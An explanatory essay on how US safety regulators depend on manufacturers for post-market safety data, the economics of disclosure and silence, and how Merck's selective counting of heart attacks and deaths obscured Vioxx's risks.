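# Regulators' Dependence on Safety Data Held by Manufacturers, and Cases of Withheld Evidence

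## How regulators come to depend on manufacturers' data

Safety regulators judge whether drugs, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft are safe enough to sell and to keep in use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers drugs and devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers road vehicles, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers aircraft. All three work mostly from evidence they did not produce. The manufacturer tests the product before sale, then gathers most of the complaints and reports of breakdowns and injuries, and does much of the analysis. Collecting and analysing safety evidence once a product is on sale or in use is called post-market surveillance.

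Regulators have good reasons to rely on manufacturers for safety data, since the manufacturer knows the product best and pays for work that taxpayers would otherwise fund. But this also gives a company with something to sell custody of the evidence against it, meaning control over where records are kept and who may read, copy, alter or delete them. Withheld evidence is safety information that a company has but does not give, in time or in full, to someone who needs it. The term covers some crimes, but also honest mistakes and much lawful conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the tobacco industry to show how private knowledge of risks undermines regulation, but cautions that the motives of AI companies may differ.

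### One event, five steps

Suppose an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, stops during the night in a hospital, and the patient suffers serious harm. Five things have to happen before the public can learn anything from the incident.

Hospital staff have to notice when a pump harms a patient, but they can easily miss the connection because the patient was already ill.

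According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page, a hospital that suspects a device played a part in a death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten work days. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless it does not know who made the device. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. So in the pump case the hospital need not tell the FDA anything until its yearly summary of death and serious injury reports, which is due by 1 January. The manufacturer opens a complaint file, probably asks for the pump back, and from then on holds the most useful evidence.

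In the third step, analysis, the manufacturer's engineers read the pump's internal log, test the parts and compare the event with earlier complaints. The hospital saw only one pump stop, but the manufacturer can find out how many had stopped before it, how many are in use, and whether a supplier had recently changed a component.

The manufacturer of a medical device decides whether an event meets the legal test for a report, writes the account and sends it to the FDA. The FDA takes charge only after that, when it publishes the report in a searchable database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Doctors and journalists who search the database are therefore reading largely the manufacturer's description of what went wrong. Laboratory tests and internal failure counts mostly stay inside the company unless it publishes them or a court or regulator demands them.

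### How much of the record the maker holds

Much the same happens with cars. Owners take a faulty vehicle to a dealer, the dealer bills the manufacturer under warranty, and the failed part goes back to the factory. Defects often show first in incidents that have not led to a claim of death, injury or property damage. In a 2023 report to Congress, *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data*, NHTSA estimated that even if it adopted every change it was proposing, its analysts would receive less than 10 percent of the data available to manufacturers on these incidents.

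That figure is a share of records, and the missing nine-tenths are consumer complaints and warranty claims, many of which must concern minor problems such as rattles. NHTSA also found that the bulk tallies it already received were among the least useful information manufacturers sent, and that descriptions of individual incidents were far more likely to reveal a defect early. More data would therefore not necessarily give the agency more warning. But a manufacturer can read any of those warranty claims, while the agency sees at most a total.

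Regulators do have some evidence of their own. Vehicle owners can complain directly to NHTSA. In aviation, the FAA receives reports of mechanical trouble from operators, and the aircraft manufacturer does not control these reports. Airlines must send them within 96 hours of the end of each daily reporting period (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), and smaller commercial operators have the same deadline (eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the regulations).

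### Three routes to market

Under American law, regulators depend on manufacturers' data in different ways. For a new drug, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) plans and pays for the clinical trials and submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug before it goes on sale. The FDA's reviewers receive data on individual patients and can rerun the sponsor's analysis, and its inspectors visit some of the trial sites. These checks give the agency a fair chance of catching a poor analysis of the trials it has been given, but they help much less with questions that no trial was designed to answer.

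Cars do not need government approval before they go on sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that a new model meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards by buying and testing a sample of vehicles and by investigating suspected defects. The system therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly reports of problems reach NHTSA once people are driving the car.

The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft can enter service, but it delegates many of the checks. At a large manufacturer, employees paid by the company do much of this checking on the agency's behalf. The FAA therefore relies on the manufacturer for the test data and, in part, for the judgement that the data are good enough.

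### When the duty to report begins

Once a product is in use, federal rules require its manufacturer to report certain safety problems. Each rule has a deadline and a reporting trigger, the event or finding that starts the legal duty. The trigger usually matters more than the deadline, which gets more attention, because the time allowed for reporting does not start until the trigger occurs.

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug company to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first learning of it, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. "Serious" covers death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects, along with other events that need treatment to prevent one of these. "Unexpected" means that the drug's current label does not list the reaction, or lists only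 a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the label lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.

Everything else goes into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. Even if a side effect already on the label turns up far more often than expected, each new case still goes into a periodic report. For reactions in studies conducted after approval, the eCFR text requires a 15-day report only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction, so the requirement depends on the company's own opinion. Whatever it decides, the company must keep its records of all known reactions, including raw data, for ten years.

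The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives device makers 30 calendar days to report to the FDA any information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five work days when the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked for faster reports on a particular kind of event.

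This rule is demanding, at least on paper, for two reasons. Under the definitions in the eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, a manufacturer counts as aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is, even a repair technician. The manufacturer must also investigate every event and hand over whatever it could learn by testing the device, and failing to look for that information does not excuse leaving it out.

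A vehicle manufacturer has five working days to report a safety defect, compared with the 15 or 30 days that the FDA usually allows. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the five days start only when someone "has determined" that the defect is related to safety, and the manufacturer normally makes that determination. NHTSA can also make it, if it has enough evidence. Courts have held that a company cannot escape the duty simply by declining to reach a conclusion, but the rule sets no fixed limit on how long an honest inquiry may take. The manufacturer does not have to supply a chronology of the warranty claims and field reports behind its decision, showing when it received each one, until it files the report. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Reporting and Notification* (2025) notice counts about 976 recall reports a year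 from some 240 manufacturers.

Congress tried to give NHTSA earlier warning of possible defects with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000. Under the Act's early-warning rules, larger manufacturers file quarterly reports that list claims and notices attributing a death or injury to a possible defect, and give totals for complaints, warranty claims and property damage. They also submit copies of certain field reports, which are accounts of failures written by company staff or representatives. They do not have to submit copies of dealers' reports or legally privileged documents.

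This brought in an average of 6,892 US death and injury incidents and 106,406 field reports a year from 2021 to 2023, according to NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2025). NHTSA can follow up on the death and injury claims by asking the manufacturer for police reports, crash data and its own assessment. In 2021 it did so for every fatal incident and 18 percent of the non-fatal injuries.

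Early warning reports can reach NHTSA long after a crash. Manufacturers have 60 days from the end of the quarter in which they receive a claim to report it, so a claim received on 2 January need not reach NHTSA until 30 May. When a member of the public complained that two trailer crashes had taken nearly three years to appear in the filings, NHTSA replied that the deadline depends on when the manufacturer receives the claim, not on when the crash happened. The rules also do not require a company to disclose a problem that it is still evaluating internally. In 2023 the agency proposed requiring a list of such evaluations every two months, but in its 2025 notice it sought to extend the existing requirements unchanged.

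An aircraft manufacturer has only 24 hours to report, the shortest deadline of all, but again the deadline runs from the company's own finding. ARSA (2023), a training sheet from the trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces the rule: the holder of a design approval must report a failure that "it determines" has led to one of a list of dangerous occurrences, such as a fire. According to a companion sheet, ARSA (2023), the holder need not report an event that improper maintenance or use caused, or one that somebody else has already reported to the FAA. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* describes a process in which the manufacturer collects information on events, investigates them and then determines which ones it needs to report.

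Rules can also set a deadline for deciding whether a problem must be reported. The eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* generally requires nuclear suppliers and plant operators to evaluate a deviation within 60 days of discovering it. The rules for cars and aircraft have no equivalent deadline.

### Five ways evidence fails to arrive

Evidence can get lost at any of the five steps, and the law treats these losses very differently. The same imaginary pump maker can illustrate each loss.

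Falsification means inventing, altering or deleting test results to make the record untrue. For example, a company might record twenty passes when three of twenty pumps failed a battery test. The best-known case involves airbag inflators from the Japanese supplier Takata. Deliberately giving a federal regulator false results is unlawful in all of these industries. In aviation, the FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) consolidated the agency's prohibitions. As Levanto notes in *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA's New Rules on Falsification*, they also cover knowingly leaving material facts out of compliance documents.

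Whether a reporting delay is illegal can depend on the product. If a medical device had injured patients, and its maker confirmed a battery fault in March but did not tell the FDA until November, that would plainly be a violation. A car company that spent the same eight months deciding whether a fault was a safety matter might have broken no rule, although drivers would have faced the same danger. A company can also break the law without causing obvious harm. While checking a complaint about trailers, NHTSA found that a manufacturer had skipped several quarters of routine production data and totals. The agency usually responds to isolated lapses by getting them corrected. Vehicle makers also have some protection from criminal penalties. Under the 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a person seeking this protection must correct the bad or missing report within about 30 days and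 must not have known that the violation would lead to a death or serious injury.

A company may also never learn what is wrong with a product because it doesn't investigate. For example, it might store forty pumps returned with the same fault without opening them. This differs from concealment because the company has no finding to hide. Device makers that do this break the rule requiring them to investigate each event. Where the duty to report depends on the company's own determination, failure to investigate is harder to punish and may leave few records for an inspector to find later.

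Partial disclosure means telling one party but not another that also needs to know. For example, the pump maker reports the battery fault to the FDA but not to the hospitals using the pumps. Whether this is lawful depends on whom the rule requires the manufacturer to notify. Vehicle recall law requires manufacturers to notify owners and dealers as well as NHTSA, whereas the device-reporting rule requires reports to the FDA and does not mention doctors or patients. The dispute over Guidant's implanted heart defibrillators centered on a gap of this kind. The gap can also be inside a regulator, when one office has information that another lacks, which was part of what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

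Selective analysis is the hardest of the five to police. It means reporting true data using a method, time window or subset that hides a risk another reasonable method shows. For example, the pump maker announces a failure rate of one in a thousand across all the pumps it has sold, but leaves out that the rate is one in fifty among pumps more than three years old. Both numbers are correct, but a regulator might call the first misleading, and the omission could be unlawful if the company knew the second and a filing required it. However, analysts have to choose some method and often disagree in good faith about which is right, and outsiders can test the choice only with the underlying records. Doctors faced this problem when they tried to judge the heart risk of the painkiller Vioxx from its published trials.

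## Why a company's silence is hard to interpret

People outside a company usually cannot see its safety records, but they can see that it has published nothing about a particular risk. Economists have studied what a sensible buyer or regulator should conclude from that since the early 1980s, and they first concluded that silence meant the company had bad news.

### The case for assuming the worst

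Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the label blank but may not lie. A seller with three apples would do better to print "at least three" than to print nothing, so buyers conclude that a box with a blank label is empty. Similarly, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the lowest number the label allows, and a seller who knows this might as well print the true number.

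In what economists call unravelling, the silent firm with the best product gains by disclosing its quality, because buyers would otherwise assume the product is average for the silent group. Once it discloses, that average falls, and the next-best firm has the same reason to disclose. This continues until only the worst firm is left, which has nothing to gain by disclosing.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. He suggested that such a model could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats whatever is missing as very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. A rational buyer's estimates of quality have to be right on average, so if hiding data makes some of them too high,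 it must make others too low. But the salesman would disclose whenever the estimate would be too low, so hiding data cannot make any estimates too high either.

If this held for drugs and cars, a law against lying would be almost enough, and lawmakers could drop the reporting duties. Grossman concluded that a duty to disclose has no benefit where disclosure costs nothing, and may do harm by leading sellers who fear lawsuits to give buyers too many irrelevant facts. But he advised "extreme caution" about that conclusion because it depends on conditions that are hard to meet.

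Disclosure has to be free, and buyers have to be able to verify and understand what the firm discloses. Grossman's example of information a buyer could not understand is a doctor who could explain his work on ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical school. Everyone also has to know that the firm has the information, and buyers have to draw the right inference when the firm does not disclose it.

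Safety evidence often fails to meet several of these conditions. A large file of trial data is expensive to prepare and hard to check, and few doctors have time to read one. In Milgrom's model, when a buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer therefore assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Selective reporting will mislead a real reader who forgets to assume this.

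### When the firm may not have looked

The most problematic condition is that everyone knows the firm has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers can rarely do.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure the managers have the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

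A company's silence about a product's safety is a warning sign but not proof of danger, because the company may never have studied the product. Suppose that half of all products of some kind are dangerous, and that a study would show for certain which ones. Each firm has run the study with probability 0.6, whether or not its product is dangerous, and publishes only good results. Out of 100 firms, 50 have dangerous products, and all 50 are silent because 30 are hiding a bad result and 20 never ran the study. Of the 50 firms with safe products, 30 publish and 20 are silent because they never ran the study. In total, 70 firms are silent and 50 of those have dangerous products, so a firm's silence raises the chance that its product is dangerous from 50 percent to about 71 percent.

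If the probability that a firm has run the study is p, the chance that a silent firm's product is dangerous is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)), or 1/(2 − p). As p approaches 1, so does this chance, as in Grossman's result.

| Probability that a firm has run the study | Chance that a silent firm's product is dangerous | Share of silent firms hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 18% |
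| 0.6 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.6, an outsider who accused all 70 silent firms of withholding evidence would be wrong about 40 of them. Of those 40, 20 have a dangerous product but don't know it.

In the same example, buyers' confusion leads them to put the risk at 71 percent. This helps a firm that knows its product is dangerous, because the true risk is 100 percent, but hurts a firm that never ran the study, because the evidence supports only 50 percent. The second firm would like to prove that it has no results, but that is hard to do. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that even an independent auditor could not certify it, since only the state can compel testimony and issue subpoenas.

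Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal just from knowing whether a study exists. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A reliable list of a company's completed studies would have some of the same effect for a regulator, even without the results, because it would move p towards 1 for every study on the list.

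### Whether people are sceptical enough

All of this assumes that buyers work out what a company's silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game. Senders had private information about quality and chose whether to report it to receivers, who then acted on the report or its absence. Reports were verifiable, so senders could only tell the truth or stay silent. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed. According to the instructions, participants worked at computer terminals without talking, for cash that depended partly on their own decisions, partly on other people's and partly on chance.

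The senders were informed and their reports could be verified, so theory predicted far more disclosure than occurred. Senders reported favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown. The amount senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding therefore seems to have been a sensible response to trusting receivers.

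An earlier version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* attributes the scarcity of voluntary disclosure in real markets to this failure of inference. A laboratory game is limited evidence for so broad a claim, and Dye's explanation also predicts that firms will withhold bad news, without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. The experiment does show that people can misread silence even when they know the other side has the information, so in real markets this error probably adds to the uncertainty Dye describes. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

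The published paper qualifies the finding by saying that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", so experienced regulators might do better than the participants did. But regulators may lack this feedback too, because they may not find out for years, if ever, that a quiet company had bad results.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages investigation

The natural remedy is to require firms to disclose what they know, but firms may respond by deliberately learning less.

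The earlier example shows why. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew was safe, nothing for one they knew was dangerous, and otherwise an amount proportional to the chance that it is safe. With no duty to disclose, a firm that skips the study gets about $29 per unit, because buyers think there is a 71 percent chance that the product is dangerous. A firm that runs the study has an even chance of finding the product safe and getting $100. If it finds the product dangerous, it stays silent and still gets $29. Its average is about $64, so the study is worth about $36 per unit sold.

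If the law requires firms to disclose every result and all of them obey, silence means that a firm has run no study. Buyers then assume a 50 percent chance that the product is dangerous and pay $50. A firm that runs the study gets either $100 or nothing, which also averages $50, so the study is worth nothing to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a study keeps some value under the duty to disclose because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns, but the study is always worth less than it would be if the firm could stay silent.

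Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that freedom to stay silent gives sellers too much incentive to investigate, because they can disclose favorable findings and withhold the rest. In his model, a duty to disclose reduces investigation by sellers and leaves society better off. He thought that buyers, such as a company that surveys land before making an offer, might need the freedom to stay silent.

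Sixteen years later Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. One reason their result differs from that of the 1994 model is that the seller in the earlier model has all the bargaining power, whereas firms in the later one have to leave some of the information's value to consumers. If demand falls in a straight line as price rises, a firm that must disclose its results gains exactly half of its study's value to society, so it investigates too little. Letting firms hide bad results then gives them an extra, though crude, incentive to do research.

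For a safety regulator, this is a weak argument for letting firms stay silent. The benefit in the model comes from buyers learning that a product they might have avoided is safe, while the extra bad news stays hidden. However, a real manufacturer that privately discovers a fault can often fix it in the next version. The model omits this benefit of silence because it assumes firms decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is. The paper offers no simple rule for when each regime is better and does not measure how much disclosure duties have actually deterred research.

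In theory, liability can remove the conflict. If a firm has to pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, buyers expect full compensation and stop caring about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it. If buyers can also protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the firm has a reason to warn them, because it pays for the injuries they fail to avoid. But this argument assumes full compensation, which is doubtful when someone dies.

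### A study cancelled because of what it might find

One reply to the objection is that the law can require firms to investigate as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control what firms find out. Safety law already requires makers of drugs and medical devices to do some investigation.

If regulators require testing, somebody has to specify the tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A manufacturer can therefore pass every required test and still know little about a risk the regulator did not think of.

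Both approaches work poorly when a company cancels a planned study because it has come to expect bad news. Suppose early data lead the company to think there is an 80 percent chance that its product is dangerous, while buyers still think the chance is 50 percent. If the company must disclose results, finishing the study gives it a 20 percent chance of earning $100 and an 80 percent chance of earning nothing, an average of $20. If it cancels, it has no result to disclose and can keep selling at $50. A company that saw only a 20 percent chance of danger would expect $80 from finishing the study, so it would go ahead. The duty to disclose therefore stops the study of the product more likely to be dangerous, which is the one patients or drivers most need.

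Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, analysed this problem using the example of a homeowner who suspects water under the foundations. They found that a duty to disclose leads the wrong people to investigate when the value of a survey lies in finding a repairable problem. Owners of sound houses pay for surveys to distinguish their houses from doubtful ones, while owners of doubtful houses avoid surveys to hide that difference.

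Buyers who know that a study is cheap and that firms with good prospects usually run it can treat its absence as a bad sign. Firms then have a reason to run the study, just as they have a reason to disclose results when buyers distrust silence. But companies also cancel studies because of cost, slow recruitment or a design flaw, and outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applied. This difficulty arises with the cardiovascular trial that Merck never ran for its painkiller Vioxx.

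If the duty to disclose were removed and buyers still paid a silent firm $29, the company with the 80 percent suspicion would average about $43 by finishing the study. It would therefore finish, but four times out of five it would keep the result to itself and buyers would get no warning. The study would still help if the company used the result to repair the product. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider requiring sellers to disclose only after the sale, which preserves more of the incentive to investigate. This suits a house better than a drug or a car, because a manufacturer sells the same product every day and a warning to past customers also reaches future ones.

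A requirement to investigate works better here, as long as the regulator knows there is something to investigate. In the example, the grounds for suspicion are in the company's early data, which a duty to report only finished results would not cover. The law would have to require the company to report the cancellation and submit the early data with its reasons. The regulator could then accept the reasons or order the study. A company that expected this could still avoid planning the study, and the regulator would then need evidence from elsewhere to know what to ask for.

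## Selective analysis of trial data in the Vioxx case

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in the United States in May 1999 and withdrew it worldwide in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. While the drug was on sale, the company gave doctors and regulators plenty of accurate data about the risk, but it often counted or compared events in ways that made the danger look smaller. Lawsuits, most of which Merck later settled, brought out internal documents about the drug's trials, so outsiders can compare what Merck reported with what its own statisticians had calculated.

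### A stomach trial with a heart result

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block COX-2, an enzyme that promotes inflammation, but they also block a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks mainly COX-2. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in November 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in the trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. But *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) points out that those trials lasted only three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease.

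Pharmacology studies had already given a theoretical reason to worry. They suggested that Vioxx lowered the body's output of prostacyclin, which discourages clotting, without lowering thromboxane, which encourages it. Merck gave the FDA these results with its 1998 application, according to the briefing Merck later wrote for the agency's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005).

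After approval, Merck tried to prove the stomach benefit in a large trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). For a median of nine months, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The Vioxx patients had a 54 percent lower rate of ulcers, bleeds and perforations, but 45 of them had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen.

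Merck saw these results in March 2000. Its head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an e-mail that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the drug's mechanism was responsible. According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*, the company said that Scolnick was recording a first impression on the day the data arrived, and that Merck then checked two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients and found no increase in such events.

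VIGOR had no placebo group, because that would have left patients with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief. The trial therefore could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some support because naproxen, like aspirin, stops blood platelets from clumping. When Merck pooled its trials for the last time in 2003, the rate of heart attack, stroke and vascular death was clearly higher on Vioxx than on naproxen (a relative risk of 1.61, where 1 means no difference), but not clearly higher than on placebo (1.14) or other painkillers (0.93).

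However, these comparisons rested on few events, and the true figure against placebo could plausibly have been between 0.77 and 1.68. VIGOR patients also had 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, so if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, a remarkably large effect. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, quotes an FDA medical officer, Shari Targum, who pointed out in February 2001 that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported such an effect. Researchers who later studied Medicaid patients in Tennessee could confirm only a mild protective effect.

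The FDA put the question to a panel of outside advisers that month. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the panel, asked whether patients on naproxen had unusually few heart attacks or patients on Vioxx had unusually many, and nobody could tell him. Berman complains that the panel never pressed the FDA to require further studies, but Kweder testified that it did recommend collecting more information.

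Merck never ran a trial of Vioxx in patients with established heart disease, although Karha and Topol's group had called for a trial that specifically measured cardiovascular risk. Instead, it relied on counting heart attacks in long placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx for other conditions, which Kweder also thought offered the best chance of an answer. Outsiders could not know whether Merck feared the results of a dedicated trial or believed it didn't need one.

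### The three missing heart attacks

VIGOR, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, which is the usual order. For heart attacks it reversed the comparison and gave the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, as 0.2. Readers had to invert that ratio to see that heart attacks were four or five times as common on Vioxx. Berman can find no good reason for the switch and thinks a careful editor would have caught it.

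The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. The journal's editors described the omission five years later in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). Including the three cases raised the number of heart attacks among Vioxx patients from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. An internal memo showed that at least two of the authors knew about the extra cases by 5 July 2000, at least two weeks before they submitted their first revision. The editors also found that somebody had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

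According to the Canadian journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. This is a reasonable defence because a fixed date prevents researchers from ending the count when the results suit them. The authors added that the three cases did not change their conclusions. That is fair for the overall comparison, since 17 heart attacks against 4 was already alarming.

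The omission mattered more for patients who had no need to take aspirin for their hearts. The paper had concluded that their heart attack risk differed from that of patients who should have been taking it, which was reassuring for those without the need. All three missing cases were among patients without the need, and including them raised that group's count of heart attacks on Vioxx from 9 to 12, against 4 on the comparison drug. Chance could still explain the difference in that group taken alone, but Curfman and colleagues called the original conclusion misleading.

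The FDA did have the three cases and published them in 2001, which is how the journal's editors first learned of them. Until November 2005, the editors assumed that the paper's authors had learned of the cases too late to include them. Doctors who read only the journal kept using the lower count.

### Which deaths to count

Merck's case for the naproxen explanation relied on the two Alzheimer's trials, which compared 25 mg of Vioxx with a placebo. Trial 078 tested whether Vioxx could prevent Alzheimer's disease in 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment, following them for up to four years. Trial 091 treated 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's for a year. Clotting events were about equally common on Vioxx and on placebo, but deaths were not, and the size of the difference depended on the method of counting them.

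In a hypothetical one-year trial, 100 elderly people take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Four people in each group die while taking their pills. Another twenty people on the drug feel unwell and stop early, and six of them die later in the year, more than two weeks after their last pill. Ten people on the placebo stop early, and one of them dies later in the year.

An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths that occur while people are taking the pills or shortly afterwards, often within 14 days. Here it gives four deaths in each group. An intention-to-treat analysis counts deaths among everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they kept taking the pills, and gives ten deaths on the drug and five on placebo.

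The on-treatment and intention-to-treat counts are both correct, but each can hide a risk. The on-treatment count misses harm when a drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it, or causes damage that continues after they stop. Intention-to-treat can obscure the risk from a drug that kills only while people are taking it. If researchers keep counting for years after most people have stopped, deaths from other causes build up in both groups and shrink the relative difference, so that eight deaths against four might become 28 against 24. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, accept this point but argue that companies should always carry out an intention-to-treat analysis, even if they planned an on-treatment one. Merck had planned to base its safety analysis in the Alzheimer's trials on intention-to-treat.

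### Two counts of the same trials

On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician summarised the deaths in an internal memo. In the intention-to-treat analysis, 34 of 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio was 2.99 (95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77), meaning that patients assigned to Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those assigned to placebo.

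In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a safety update on the same two trials. The company reported 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not indicate any specific increased risk.

| Analysis | Trial 091 deaths, Vioxx v placebo | Trial 078 deaths, Vioxx v placebo | Both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal memo, April 2001 | 13 v 3 | 21 v 9 | 34 v 12 |
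| Merck's update to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 v 8 | 15 v 9 | 29 v 17 |

In trial 078, the update counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of stopping, which removed six deaths from the Vioxx group and none from the placebo group. In trial 091, Merck instead widened the window to include the three months after the main study ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Both changes narrowed the gap between the groups, and together they cut the crude ratio of death rates from about 2.9 to about 1.7. Psaty and Kronmal found no clear explanation in the update of how Merck had arrived at its counts. That does not prove that anyone chose the windows for their effect on the results, and the extra three months in trial 091 were a planned phase of the study.

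The FDA noticed the higher death rate on Vioxx anyway. On 5 December 2001 it wrote to Merck to ask whether trial 078's safety monitoring board and ethics committees knew about it, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing the trial. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had not told the ethics committees, because it did not believe there was a safety issue, and the trial had no safety monitoring board. Kweder nevertheless told the Senate three years later that all of Merck's trials of long-term use had such boards, including the Alzheimer's studies.

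Merck also said that it did not want the staff running the trial to know who was taking Vioxx. Researchers do have to guard against that, which is partly why trials have independent monitoring boards that can look at the results by group while everyone else stays blind. Trial 078 had no such board and ran for about two more years, during which another 20 people died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Psaty and Kronmal believe a board would have stopped the trial early, partly because patients on Vioxx were also more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease.

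The choice of counting method cannot fully explain Merck's reply to the FDA. A month before the FDA wrote, Merck staff had circulated slides that combined data from these two trials and a third, unpublished one. Deaths were 2.56 times as common on Vioxx in the intention-to-treat analysis and 2.43 times as common in the on-treatment analysis, and neither increase appeared to be due to chance. The journal articles on the two main trials, published in 2004 and 2005, gave the numbers of deaths in the text without a statistical test and described Vioxx as generally well tolerated.

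### Merck's answer

When Psaty and Kronmal's article appeared in April 2008, Merck lawyer Jim Fitzpatrick said its allegations had been "made and rebutted in the litigation". KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reported that he and a company spokesman also said Merck had later sent the FDA revised mortality data. Merck sent the data in 2003 without detailed analysis or comment, and Psaty objected that the company had spread the figures over several qualified reports that obscured the total.

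Merck gave a fuller defence in its 2005 briefing. It acknowledged that deaths were significantly more common on Vioxx even in the final on-treatment count, 36 against 19. But the patients died of many different causes with no clear pattern, and confirmed clotting events were no more common on Vioxx over the whole four years. Merck also had post-treatment information for fewer than half of the patients in trial 078, and it had followed those in the Vioxx group for longer, a median of 29 weeks against 20. Longer follow-up alone would reveal more deaths in the Vioxx group, though probably not the 17 against 5 that Merck recorded. At least half of those 17 died almost a year or longer after their last pill, which makes it harder to blame the drug.

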